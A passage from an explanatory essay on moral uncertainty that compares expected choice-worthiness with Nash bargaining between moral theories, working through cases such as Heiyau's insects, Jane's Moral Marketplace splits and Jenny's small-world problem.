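Measuring from each theory's worst outcome creates a different problem, because the worst outcome depends on which options are listed. If Abdullah, evenly divided between his two theories, leaves out the rat experiments, his disagreement point is (10, 0) and the Nash rule picks the disease project. If he includes them, the disagreement point falls to (−50, 0) and the rule picks the cash transfers, the same reversal that equalising variance produced. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that he can avoid this reversal by taking each theory's worst outcome from the Pareto frontier only.

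Removing options on the frontier can still change the result. If the three animal campaigns dropped off the donor's list, value system 1's worst outcome would be the vaccine, with a score of 5. The disagreement point would move from (0, 0) to (5, 0), and the clinic's chance would rise from 20% to 60%, even though no animal campaign had any chance of winning before. So Nash's last axiom does little to protect her from such changes unless something other than her list of options sets the disagreement point.

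The random dictator point also depends on the options, but only on each theory's favourite. It fits a parliament well, since it is what the delegates would get without a deal. Greaves uses it in her slides. None of the five grants is at least as good as (6, 4) on both value systems, so the donor must use a lottery. If the clinic's chance is t, the gains are 5t − 1 and 3 − 7t. Both are positive when t is between 20% and about 43%, and their product is highest at about 31%.

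Her credences now count twice, as they did when Armstrong rescaled theories from this point. The effect is small here, since the clinic's chance would still be about 31% with equal exponents. Random dictatorship seems the best of these candidates, though mainly because the alternatives have worse problems.

Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, suggests a way to avoid choosing a starting point. He imagines two flatmates who must agree on rules for cooking, cleaning and playing music. If they fail to agree, they will still live together, but the problem doesn't specify how. Two theories in one mind are in a similar situation. Vartiainen shows that if the axioms are extended to cover the starting point, one rule satisfies them all. The rule is to consider every pair of available outcomes, treat one as the agreement and the other as the starting point,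 and pick the pair with the largest product of gains.

This rule funds the vaccine with certainty when the donor's credences are the exponents. It starts from a lottery with a one-in-three chance of the clinic and a two-in-three chance of a lesser animal campaign. That lottery makes the product as large as possible, but the donor has no other reason to think her theories would fall back on it. The method gives a definite answer but doesn't explain why a compromise should start there.

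### Caution between theories

Taking the logarithm of the Nash product turns it into a sum without changing which option comes first:

log of the Nash product = p₁ × log(gain₁) + p₂ × log(gain₂) + …

This is the expected logarithm of the gain, with the expectation taken over which theory is true. It has the same form as MEC, except that MEC averages the scores themselves. *The Geometric Expectation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly describes Nash bargaining as a response to uncertainty about who one is.

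The logarithm rises more slowly as the gain grows. Increasing a gain from 1 to 2 adds as much to the logarithm as increasing it from 5 to 10. A person who follows the rule will therefore give up some expected choice-worthiness to avoid doing badly on any of her theories.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with two acts and two equally probable theories. Suppose we toss a fair coin. Act A scores 2 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2 if the coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. Act B scores 2 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2 either way. If these numbers are on a common scale, both acts have an expected choice-worthiness of 1.5, so MEC ranks them equally. But act A's expected score is 1.5 on each theory, so from a disagreement point of (0, 0) its Nash product is 1.5. Act B's is about 1.41, so the Nash rule selects act A.

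The rule is therefore cautious about moral risk but not about factual risk. Under act A, the person may well end up with a score of 1, but that depends on a coin flip as well as on which theory is true, and each theory averages over the coin flip before the bargaining begins.

At first sight, this caution seems to explain why many people with moral doubts like James's feel a strong pull towards splitting their donations, which MEC cannot explain. James, another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, has a charitable budget and is unsure, for moral rather than factual reasons, whether relieving poverty or improving animal welfare does more good per dollar. If each extra dollar does as much good as the last, under MEC he should give everything to one cause unless the two are exactly tied. Under the Nash rule, if he measures from each theory's worst outcome and has 60% credence in the theory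 that favours poverty relief, he should give 60% of the money to that cause and 40% to animals.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this success is misleading. According to both theories, splitting the budget 60–40 is exactly as good as a lottery with a 60% chance that all the money goes to poverty relief and a 40% chance that it all goes to animals. The Nash rule therefore treats the two as equally good. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery.

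One possible defence is that if thousands of donors each tossed a coin, the total would be split in about the right proportions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this uses a theory of moral doubt to solve a problem of coordination, and that it would be better to settle how to handle moral doubt first. In her slides, Greaves adds that the pull towards splitting is just as strong when a donor is unsure about the facts, such as which of two charities is better run. The Nash rule gives no reason to split in that case, so it probably doesn't explain the pull when the doubt is moral.

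The complaint is fair, but it is no reason to prefer MEC, which also treats the split and the matching lottery as equally good because both theories do. It shows only that James's wish to split his budget is poor evidence for the Nash rule. If he would mind the coin toss, he should probably drop the assumption that each dollar does as much good as the last. With diminishing returns, MEC can recommend splitting too.

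### When a lottery beats everything in it

The donor's lottery has a product of 5.84, compared with 5.72 for the vaccine and 0 for the clinic, so the rule ranks the lottery above both grants it could produce. No version of MEC can do that, because under MEC a lottery's total is an average of its results' totals. If a point on value system 2's scale is worth about 1.07 points on value system 1's, MEC ranks the clinic, the vaccine and every lottery over the two equally. It would then permit the 20–80 lottery but not require it.

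The rule therefore violates independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change which is preferred. This is a different condition from Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose James is evenly divided between his two theories and measures each theory's gains from its worst outcome. Giving everything to poverty relief and giving everything to animals both have a Nash product of 0, so they tie. If each option is then mixed, half and half, with giving everything to poverty relief, the first mixture still gives everything to poverty relief for certain, and its product is still 0. The second is a coin toss between the causes, which has a higher product, so the rule ranks it above the first, although independence requires them to tie. Since every version of MEC satisfies independence, no choice of exchange rate could make MEC and the Nash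 rule agree in all cases.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not count this as an objection in itself, because any rule that differs from every version of MEC must violate an axiom of expected utility theory. Some economists take it more seriously. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) considers an arbitrator who must give an indivisible object to one of two people. Under both the Nash rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the arbitrator should toss a coin. Peitler objects that a rational arbitrator could not prefer the toss to each of its possible results.

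Peitler also explains why the toss might still seem attractive. People may care about having had a fair chance, and if so, a public toss gives them something a secret one would not. A toss is also a natural way to break a tie and stops a biased arbitrator from helping a friend. None of these reasons requires the arbitrator to prefer a secret toss to simply awarding the object. The argument is even stronger for moral theories, which have no feelings about whether a draw was fair.

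The donor would also have trouble acting on the lottery's result. Suppose she draws lots between the clinic and the vaccine but has not yet sent the money. If she applies the rule again, she has to draw lots again, because the lottery has a higher product than either grant. She would never make a grant unless she treated the first draw as binding. A defender of the rule can say that the draw is binding because the delegates agreed to the lottery in advance and would hold each other to the result. But the donor would then be making the grant because of a bargain that nobody actually made, when she could still choose something that her rule ranks higher.

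Peitler's alternative sets each player's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at the best available outcome, then maximises the sum. A weighted version could use the donor's credences. With (0, 0) as the disagreement point, she would fund the clinic, as under Lockhart's rule. With the random dictator point, she would give the clinic about a 43% chance. Value system 1 would then get 7.14, and value system 2 would get 4, the same as it would get without a deal. The rule satisfies the axioms of expected utility in each problem, but one side gets all the gains, which hardly looks like a compromise.

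Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, arrive at a similar sum, in which each person's worst available option scores 0 and their best scores 1. Applied to theories, this is Lockhart's rule. Under one of their axioms, removing an option should not affect how the others compare if each person is indifferent between that option and some lottery over the remaining ones. The donor's two lesser campaigns meet that condition, so dropping them should not change her choice between the clinic and the vaccine. Equalising variance over the whole list violates this axiom. The axioms give Lockhart's rule a better defence than his comparison with an election did.

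### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

The strongest reason to prefer bargaining to MEC is probably that it is less prone to fanaticism. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Heiyau is almost sure insects are not sentient. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human. Even a very small chance that they suffer seems to outweigh everything else, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them, although she is almost certain this is a waste.

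Suppose Heiyau has 99% credence in a theory that favours an ordinary project and 1% in one that favours the insects. If these are the only two options and she measures from each theory's worst outcome, the Nash rule gives the insects a 1% chance. The size of the stakes makes no difference, because multiplying every score on the second theory by a billion would multiply all the Nash products by a common factor. Kaczmarek and colleagues make this point about a donor who gives a tiny credence to a religion on which a donation can save a soul from eternal damnation. The donor's bargain stays the same however bad damnation is on that religion.

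However, a theory with 1% credence can still win outright. Call the ordinary project A and the insect project B. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash rule picks B for certain when

p₂/p₁ > [(CW₁(A) − CW₁(B)) / (CW₁(B) − CW₁(d))] × [(CW₂(B) − CW₂(d)) / (CW₂(B) − CW₂(A))]

With credences of 1% and 99%, the left side is 1/99. The right side can be smaller only if failing to agree would be terrible on the probable theory and not too bad on the improbable one. Suppose the probable theory gives the ordinary project 1, the insect project 0 and the disagreement point −100, while the improbable theory gives them 0, 1 and 0. The right side is then 1/100 × 1, which is less than 1/99, so Heiyau should devote herself to the insects. The probable theory's delegates would accept almost anything to avoid a breakdown, so the improbable theory's delegates can hold out for everything they want.

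It is hard to say how often this would happen in practice, because it depends on the disagreement point, and there is no fact about what the disagreement point should be. If Heiyau uses the random dictator point, the insects always get a 1% chance in this two-option case. If she uses "doing nothing", and doing nothing would be a disaster according to the theory she believes, the improbable theory may decide what she does. The rule replaces one kind of fanaticism with a rarer one, in which a theory has more influence the less it would lose if bargaining failed.

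Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's own example also shows a limit of bargaining. Heiyau doubts whether insects are sentient, which many people would call a question of fact. If she is certain that all suffering matters and unsure only whether insects suffer, she has just one moral theory. That theory ranks lotteries by their expected choice-worthiness, so the enormous number of insects still determines her choice. Bargaining prevents this only if her doubt is about morality, for example about whether such simple creatures count even if they can suffer. She would therefore need to know which kind of doubt she has, and the same problem arose for ignoring moral doubt altogether.

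Scale invariance also protects theories on which very little is at stake. If the choice of grant makes only a trivial difference on one theory, the Nash rule still gives that theory as much influence as an equally probable one with the same pattern of scores on which the choice is momentous. On a theory where the choice makes no difference at all, no option is better than the disagreement point, so the theory's gain is always 0 and so is every Nash product. Greaves notes in her slides that the rule then recommends almost nothing. A donor with even a 1% credence that nothing matters could not use it to choose a grant.

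Leaving out any theory that is indifferent between all the options solves the problem, but a theory's influence then jumps from nothing to its full share as soon as it has the slightest preference. Under MEC, an indifferent theory adds the same amount to every option, and a nearly indifferent one has almost no effect. The Nash rule does worse here because it ignores the size of the stakes, which is also why it resists fanaticism.

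In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC. They disliked its attitude to moral risk, and they worried that its advice can change when a person settles several decisions together instead of one at a time. They thought fanaticism was the most plausible reason to disagree. A summary on the website of the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford research centre that issued the working paper, still gives this verdict. In the article they published in 2024, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead leave open whether bargaining is better or worse than a version of MEC that sets exchange rates by the structure of each theory's scores, as variance normalisation does.

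The argument from fanaticism is much weaker against that version of MEC. If Heiyau rescales her two theories so that their scores for the two projects have an equal spread, the improbable theory can't have enormous stakes either. Under MEC, she should then choose the ordinary project for certain, whereas the Nash rule still gives the insects a 1% chance.

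## Giving each theory a share of the resources

A disagreement point is easier to identify when the bargainers own things. If Bill and Jack can't agree on a swap, each goes home with what he brought. In their Moral Marketplace Theory, Kaczmarek and colleagues give moral theories a similar fallback. They divide a person's resources among her theories in proportion to her credences and imagine a delegate for each theory who owns its share. Delegates can spend their shares on anything the person could, and they can make contracts with each other. If no contract benefits everyone, the proportional split stands as the disagreement point, and each delegate spends her share as her theory recommends.

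When several contracts would benefit everyone, they choose the one with the highest Nash product, using equal exponents. The exponents are equal because the credences have already determined the shares and would otherwise count twice, as they did when the donor bargained from the random dictator point.

Two of the paper's three authors had already developed versions of the idea. Plant used everyday cases to sketch what he called internal bargaining in *Wheeling and dealing* (2022). Lloyd worked out a more detailed model of owners who trade in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (2022).

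### Splitting a fortune

In a case called Torn Up, Jane intends to give away her fortune. One theory she takes seriously favours deworming pills for distant children, and the other favours soup kitchens near her home. Each theory's delegate wants to spend her whole share on her own cause, and neither has anything to offer the other, so Jane should split the money in proportion to her credences. Kaczmarek and colleagues find this answer intuitive, partly because neither charity affects the other's work and Jane expects no other decision of comparable importance on either theory.

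MEC almost never recommends such a split. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives d% of her money to deworming, the first theory's score is 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d, and the second's is d + 5(100 − d) = 500 − 4d. Her expected total is then:

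0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

Each extra percentage point for deworming adds 0.8, so she should give deworming everything, which scores 340 compared with 308 for a 60–40 split. The highest point on a straight line is at one end unless the line is flat, which here would require credences of exactly 50–50. Even then, MEC would permit a split but not require one.

When returns diminish, however, MEC can recommend dividing a budget, though the split matches Jane's credences only by coincidence. Suppose each theory counts only the good done by its favourite charity, and that good grows with the logarithm of the money the charity receives. If the theories' units match, Jane's expected total is highest with a 60–40 split, the same as her credences. If the good grows with the square root of the money instead, she should give about 69% to deworming. If it grows with the logarithm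 but a unit on the second theory is worth two on the first, she should give deworming only about 43%.

Whether returns diminish quickly enough to matter depends on how much the donor spends. In the comments on Chappell's *The train to crazy town* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argues that MEC already leads to diversification because each cause becomes less cost-effective as spending rises. Another replies that almost all decision-makers in effective altruism spend too little to have this effect. The first then asks why grantmakers who care about impact fund so many projects, and the second answers that donors may not be following the theory. Jane's fortune probably wouldn't change the returns to deworming much, but a foundation that spends a billion dollars a year may have to account for diminishing returns.

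The proportional split also differs from a lottery for the whole fortune when a theory is averse to risk. In an example from Lloyd, a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health. The theory values a share of the money at its square root, so a 60% chance of the whole budget is only as good as getting 36% of it for certain (√0.36 = 0.6). If the other theory is neutral about risk and the two bargain from the random dictator point, global health gets only about half the money. If each theory instead owns its share, the fallback is 60% for certain, and global health keeps the full 60%. This is an advantage of the proposal, since it is hard to see why a theory should get less money because it is averse to risk.

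### Trades between owners

In another case, Procreation, Jane is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is seriously wrong even if they would be happy. She can fund a fertility programme that leads to two more births, a contraception programme that prevents two, or bed nets against malaria. Let f, c and m be the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the theories these scores:

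CW₁ = 10f − 10c + 3m

CW₂ = −10f + 10c + 3m

If each delegate funds her favourite programme, the births cancel out and both theories score 0. If both delegates buy bed nets instead, both theories score 3. But each delegate has a reason to break a promise to buy bed nets.

| What the two halves fund | Total utilitarianism | Anti-natalism |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility and contraception | 0 | 0 |
| Bed nets and bed nets | 3 | 3 |
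| Fertility and bed nets | 6.5 | −3.5 |
| Bed nets and contraception | −3.5 | 6.5 |

Each delegate does better by funding her own programme, whatever the other does, so they need a binding contract to cooperate. If they fail to agree, both get a payoff of 0, which makes the disagreement point (0, 0). The Nash product then simplifies to 9m² − 100(f − c)², where m is the share of the money spent on bed nets and f and c are the shares spent on the delegates' own programmes. The product is highest when m = 1, so Jane should spend everything on bed nets.

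Toby Ord defended the same conclusion in 2015 for separate people with different moral views, and called such exchanges moral trade. Those people actually own their money, whereas a theory counts as an owner only because the person decides to treat it as one.

The bed-net deal also needs fairly even credences. If total utilitarianism has more than 65% of the money, its delegate does better by funding fertility and letting the other side cancel some of the effect. Plant discusses a similar case in which one theory has £1,000 and the other has £1. He suggests that the richer side might refuse to trade, leaving each to fund its own cause. With the scores above, a smaller deal is still possible. Suppose the shares are 80% and 20%. The contraception money cancels an equal amount of fertility money, so moving both amounts to bed nets raises both theories' scores by 1.2. Under the Nash rule, Jane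 would give about 56% to fertility, 44% to bed nets and nothing to contraception.

The delegates can also exchange different kinds of resource. Lloyd imagines Kathleen, who must plan both her career and her donations. Under one of her theories, the world most needs her to do climate research, and under the other, it most needs her donations to global health. The climate delegate can buy extra working hours from the health delegate with money, including the wages from her research. Kathleen then spends more of her time on climate research than her credence in the climate theory alone would suggest, but gives all her money to global health. If she starts out in debt, she divides the debt between the theories in the same proportions.

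### How the bargain depends on the number of theories

The donor with five possible grants can use the same method if she can divide her money and returns don't diminish. Without a deal, she spends 60% on the clinic and 40% on cage reform, which scores the same as the random dictator point. With equal exponents, the best deal again gives about 31% to the clinic and the rest to the vaccine.

Now suppose she divides value system 2 into two identical theories with 20% credence each. Together they still own 40% of the money, and the disagreement point stays the same. But the Nash product now has three factors, two of which are value system 2's gain, so the clinic's share falls from 31% to about 28%. Plant lists insensitivity to how one counts theories among the advantages of internal bargaining. The shares have this advantage, but a bargain that gives every delegate an equal exponent does not.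 Using credences as exponents, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do, would remove the problem but would count the credences twice, once in the shares and once in the exponents.

Lloyd avoids Nash's rule for a different reason. It assumes that each theory ranks lotteries by their expected value, and some theories don't. He considers only outcomes that are on the Pareto frontier and at least as good as the fallback for everyone. Each delegate scores an outcome by the fraction of these outcomes that she likes no better than it, and the person picks the outcome whose lowest score is highest. Suppose three delegates rank three outcomes as follows:

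| | Delegate 1 | Delegate 2 | Delegate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | X | Z | Y |
| Second | Y | Y | X |
| Worst | Z | X | Z |

Y scores at least two thirds with everyone, while X and Z each score only one third with someone. The rule therefore selects Y.

Splitting a theory into identical copies makes no difference under this rule, because only the lowest score matters. But adding several outcomes that closely resemble one side's favourite can move the compromise towards that side. Lloyd assumes that each resource has a privileged measure, such as hours for time, so that counting outcomes isn't arbitrary. This helps with money and working hours, but it is less clear what measure would work for a list of distinct actions.

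### Choices that can't be divided

A literal proportional split can be disastrous. In the Mining Safari example, ten giraffes are trapped in Shaft A of a flooding mine and twenty canaries in Shaft B. The person deciding has time to block only one shaft fully. Partly blocking both would kill every animal, while blocking neither would save some of each. The person is evenly divided between the views of the philosophers Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan. Singer values a canary's life as much as a giraffe's, while Kagan, in this example, values it a quarter as much.

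| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block Shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block Shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

If each delegate used half the bricks as her theory recommends, all the animals would die. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore suggest giving each delegate a lottery ticket instead, with a chance of deciding equal to the credence in her theory. Without a deal, the Singer delegate would choose Shaft B and the Kagan delegate Shaft A, for expected scores of 15 and 7.5. A contract to block neither shaft, whoever wins, gives them 16 and 8. Both gain, and this is also the Nash solution. (The case describes six giraffes and twelve canaries surviving, which would actually score 18 and 9 and make the deal better still.)

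With the scores in the table, MEC's answer depends on how the two theories' values are compared. If a giraffe's life is worth the same on both views, the person should block Shaft B, but if a canary's life is worth the same on both, she should block Shaft A. The bargain is the same either way, because changing a theory's unit doesn't affect it.

The lottery is harder to accept when the delegates have nothing to trade. In a trolley case, the only way to save two strangers is to push a man with a heavy backpack into the trolley's path, which would kill him. The person has 10% credence in a theory that recommends this and 90% in one that forbids it. One delegate wants the chance of pushing to be as high as possible, and the other wants it as low as possible, so they can't make a deal. The lottery then gives the person a 10% chance of killing the man, although she is 90% sure that this would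 be wrong.

The three authors disagree about this result. One finds randomising plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version in which, as in Newberry and Ord's parliament, the delegates bargain as if the lottery were real, and the person then does whatever it would most probably have selected. In the trolley case she doesn't push, which is a more sensible outcome than in the first version. But, as in the parliament, the second version can leave a theory with less than its delegate would have expected without a deal. The authors leave open which version is better.

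Some choices fall between these cases, such as distributing a hundred grants that can't be divided. Lloyd would hold a separate lottery for each grant instead of one for all of them. A theory with 60% credence would usually get between 55 and 65 grants, and the more grants there were, the closer its share would be to 60%.

### Worldview diversification in philanthropy

Some large donors already divide their money in a similar way. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that directs the giving of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, adopted what its co-founder Holden Karnofsky called worldview diversification, which means putting significant resources behind each worldview it finds plausible. A worldview can include beliefs about facts as well as values. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite this as a sign that proportional splitting already influences billions of dollars in donations. The organisation, now called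 Coefficient Giving, has been less specific about how to divide resources. It says that worldview diversification doesn't require an even split, and it also gives practical reasons for working on many causes, such as applying lessons from one area to another.

Fixed budgets can waste money even according to the worldviews that receive them. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, notes that giving each cause a set amount every year implies different relative values for the causes from year to year. Suppose that the last dollar spent could help either one patient or ten hens in the first year, and either one patient or two hens in the second. Moving a dollar from patients to hens in the first year and one back in the second would help eight more hens and just as many patients. Sempere thinks that trades between worldviews could probably fix this, but that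 finding them would require better estimates and more comparisons across causes. Bargaining doesn't require a common scale for the worldviews' values, but someone still has to estimate how much each worldview would gain from a trade.

Chappell defends diversification as protection against bad reasoning. He thinks MEC may suit ideal agents but is too risky for people, who often can't find the flaw in a plausible argument for an extreme conclusion. If a person who diversifies gives a worldview more credence than it deserves, it still gets only a share of her resources. He allows that one donor might still give everything to a neglected cause to balance what the rest of society does.

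This defence is more modest than the Moral Marketplace Theory. It gives fallible people a reason to split their resources, but it doesn't show that someone who reasoned perfectly should do so. It also applies equally to factual and moral mistakes. Chappell admits that the sizes of the shares are partly arbitrary, and he doubts that the shares could reflect the stakes without letting one worldview take over again.

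### Why credence should confer ownership

It isn't obvious why 60% credence in a theory should entitle it to 60% of the money. People usually acquire property by earning, buying or inheriting it, and none of these applies to a theory. Credence measures only how likely a theory is to be true. For example, someone who thinks one of two charities has a 60% chance of being better run doesn't owe 40% of her money to the other.

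Lloyd accepts that splitting resources in proportion to doubts about facts looks like a bias. For example, savers offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their money in bonds, while similar savers offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four fifths in stocks. But he finds that his intuition in favour of splitting between moral theories survives reflection much better.

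He also argues for treating the two kinds of doubt differently. A gambler who bets on a die thousands of times can expect the losses to even out, which supports maximising expected winnings. Moral errors don't even out, because a theory that is wrong about one choice will be wrong about every other choice of exactly the same kind. But this doesn't clearly separate moral doubt from factual doubt. A donor who is unsure whether a vaccine works will be right or wrong about every dose, yet that gives her no reason to spend in proportion to her doubts.

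Lloyd's main argument is an analogy with markets. Moral doubt often feels like being pulled in different directions by parts of oneself, and much of the conflict comes from scarcity. With unlimited money, the donor could fund everything that any of her theories recommended. In a market, people deal with scarcity by owning property and trading it. This is a good argument for allowing trades, but not for any particular division of resources at the start. Dividing by credence is a natural choice if the theories' stakes can't be compared, though someone who thinks they can be may want to give more to a theory with higher stakes.

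If someone moves all her credence from one theory to a version on which everything matters a hundred times as much, most of her decisions could change under MEC, but none would under Lloyd's approach. Lloyd replies that theories can't be compared in this way. He even denies that a utilitarian who counts only humans and one who also counts animals must value a human life equally, since humans are all that matters on the first view and only part of what matters on the second. His approach therefore suits people who doubt such comparisons much better than people who think that Thomas, in the earlier case about human and animal welfare, can really wonder how much is at stake.

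Ownership limits fanaticism. A theory with a 1% credence starts with 1% of the resources, however high the stakes would be if it were true, and no contract can leave the other theories worse off than if they had kept the remaining 99%. The protection is weaker if the improbable theory could use its 1% to do something catastrophic by the other theories' standards, since their delegates might then give up a lot of their resources to prevent it.

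### Owners who don't care about money

George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car when a letter arrives asking him to donate the money for bed nets. He mostly believes a commonsense theory on which donating is admirable but optional. He also has some credence in Singer's view that keeping the money would be seriously wrong. Both views permit donating, but only the commonsense theory permits keeping the money, so MEC seems to require him to donate everything, even if he has little credence in Singer's view.

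In the marketplace, the Singer delegate donates her share. The commonsense delegate is indifferent between the car and the bed nets, and the Singer delegate has nothing to offer her. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that either use of the commonsense share is appropriate, so George may donate everything or only the share that matches his credence in Singer's view. Plant similarly concludes that someone with 10% credence in this demanding view would give away roughly 10% of their resources, or perhaps a little more.

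This makes morality less demanding, but it conflicts with Pareto optimality, one of the conditions behind the Nash rule, because donating the commonsense share would be better on one theory and worse on neither. The Nash formula can't settle the question, because an indifferent theory makes every Nash product zero. The stipulation also weakens one of the best reasons for taking moral doubt seriously. If George may buy the car, it is hard to explain why the diner in the earlier case should choose the risotto over the foie gras. A defender could say that common sense gives some weight to George's own interests and so is not indifferent. In that case, its delegate would have a reason to keep the money unless the other side offered something in return.

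### Past spending and changed beliefs

Once theories own resources, it seems that they could also be owed something. Suppose a person divides her credence equally between two theories, and their delegates agree that the first will direct all of this year's donations and the second all of next year's. The person ignores the agreement and splits this year's money equally. Lloyd says that this gives the first delegate no claim on next year's donations. The agreement settles what the person should do but doesn't guarantee that she will do it. The person acted inappropriately this year, but next year's money should still go where the second theory recommends.

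If the person loses most of her credence in the second theory before its year arrives, Lloyd thinks that theory's delegate should also lose most of its claim under the contract. He would work out what to do now by imagining that the person had always had her present credences and evidence, and asking which contracts the delegates would have made. This way, she doesn't spend money according to beliefs she has abandoned. But the resulting plan may suit the imagined past better than the real one. For example, if she has already given one charity all the money it can use, a plan that assumes she funded a different charity could have her give to the first one again.

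The delegates might not let her study ethics at all, since doing so could change her beliefs. Plant worries that a delegate whose theory was likely to lose credence would oppose it, and leaves the problem open. Lloyd answers that each delegate is certain their own theory is true, and so expects good evidence to support it. In his example, two delegates with equal shares can reach a compromise worth 900 points to each, while full control would be worth 1,000. If an infallible oracle could reveal the true theory, each delegate would expect to gain full control, so both would agree to give up any amount below 100 points to consult it. MEC gives the same limit. But the delegates agree only because both are sure of winning, and the person knows that at least one of them is wrong.

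## How many decisions to settle in one bargain

Before a person's theories can bargain, she has to decide what they are bargaining over. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how much this matters with the case of Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and a commonsense theory.

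| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Commonsense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction-risk work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction-risk work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund homeless support | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund homeless support | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny settles both choices in one bargain, then under the Nash rule she should let the two die and fund extinction-risk work. Measured from each theory's worst outcome on the Pareto frontier, which is −10, this compromise gives each theory a gain of 19. Killing the one instead would add one point on total utilitarianism but reduce the commonsense theory's gain to zero. The rule selects the compromise whenever her credence in total utilitarianism is between 5% and 95%.

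If she applies the rule to one choice at a time, she has to toss a fair coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected score is 0 on both theories, 9 points below the compromise. She has a one-in-four chance of killing someone and giving the money to homeless support, an outcome 18 points worse than the compromise on both theories.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the separate choices small worlds and the combined choice a grander world. In the grander world, the Nash rule can reflect stakes without comparing them across theories. The donation matters 19 times as much as the killing under total utilitarianism, and the reverse is true under the commonsense theory, so the result matches each theory's preferred option on the choice that matters more by that theory's standards. When there are only two options, the size of the gap between them under each theory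 doesn't affect the result.

### Why MEC gives the same answer both ways

Suppose the numbers in the table are on a common scale. The expected choice-worthiness of the four combinations, from top to bottom, is 0, 9, −9 and 0, so under MEC Jenny should choose the compromise. She ends up with the same combination if she makes the choices separately. Letting the two die scores 1 point lower on total utilitarianism and 19 points higher on the commonsense theory, which raises expected choice-worthiness by (19 − 1)/2 = 9. Funding extinction-risk work also raises it by 9.

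The answers match because each theory's score for a combination is its score for the killing plus its score for the donation. MEC averages these sums, so Jenny gets the highest total by choosing the option with the highest average in each decision. The Nash rule multiplies the theories' gains, so the effect of an extra point in one decision depends on how much each theory gains in the other.

The compromise wins as long as a point on the commonsense theory is worth more than 1/19 of a point and less than 19 points on total utilitarianism, so Jenny doesn't need a precise exchange rate.

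Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add the condition that all the theories must treat the two issues as separable. If the person Jenny might kill were the only scientist who could run the extinction project, she would have to consider the choices together. Someone certain of a single moral theory would have to do the same, so this problem is not specific to MEC.

MEC loses its advantage if Jenny rescales her theories within each choice. The gap of 1 and the gap of 19 then count equally, so both choices are ties and she may pick any of the four combinations, including the one that is bad on both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that MEC also has a small-worlds problem when it relies on normalisation. Rescaling once over all four combinations avoids the problem here, because the two columns contain the same four numbers.

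### One bargain for a whole life

Newberry and Ord face the same question about their parliament, which could vote on a single dinner, on dinners in general, or on everything a person will ever do. They admit that a parliament that takes decisions one by one can choose a series that is worse, according to every theory, than another available series.

This can happen even if every vote is decided by plurality rather than by chance. Suppose a person divides her credence equally among three theories and puts three motions to her parliament. Rejecting a motion scores 0 under every theory, and passing it scores as follows.

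| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion A | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Motion B | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| Motion C | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each motion passes with two thirds of the votes, and every theory ends up worse off than if the parliament had rejected all three. Delegates who considered the motions together could agree to reject them.

A parliament that met once and settled a whole life would never make this mistake, and it would spare the person an arbitrary decision about when to hold a vote. But she could not work out what it would decide. Someone who faces one yes-or-no choice a month for ten years has more than 10³⁶ possible combinations to consider, and a complete plan would also have to cover everything she might learn. Newberry and Ord accept that such a parliament would offer little or no practical guidance.

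Someone who is certain of one moral theory also finds it hard to plan a life, as a defender of bargaining could point out, but she can usually simplify the problem by dealing with separable choices one at a time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that the Nash rule doesn't allow this. They think a usable theory should give roughly the same advice however a person divides up her decisions, a condition they call small-world consistency.

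The mathematics of the Nash rule partly solves this problem. If each theory's weight is its credence divided by its gain, no available outcome has a higher weighted sum than the one the rule picks. In Jenny's case both weights are 0.5/19. If she knew them in advance, she could make each choice separately by comparing weighted sums, as under MEC, and still reach the compromise. For separable choices, settling a whole life in one bargain therefore amounts to fixing an exchange rate between the theories and keeping it. However, to calculate the rate she must estimate how much each theory would gain over her whole life, which requires a forecast of the decisions she will face. The need for such a forecast was also the main difficulty with equalising variance over all her decisions.

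Newberry and Ord leave the choice of motions to common sense, and they note that other work on moral uncertainty also takes the decision to be made as given. This is reasonable practical advice, but it doesn't help Jenny. Common sense groups decisions by subject, so it would treat a killing and a donation as separate matters. Yet theories often gain most by trading across unrelated subjects, because that is where they are likely to disagree about what is most important.

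### Plans a person can decide on now

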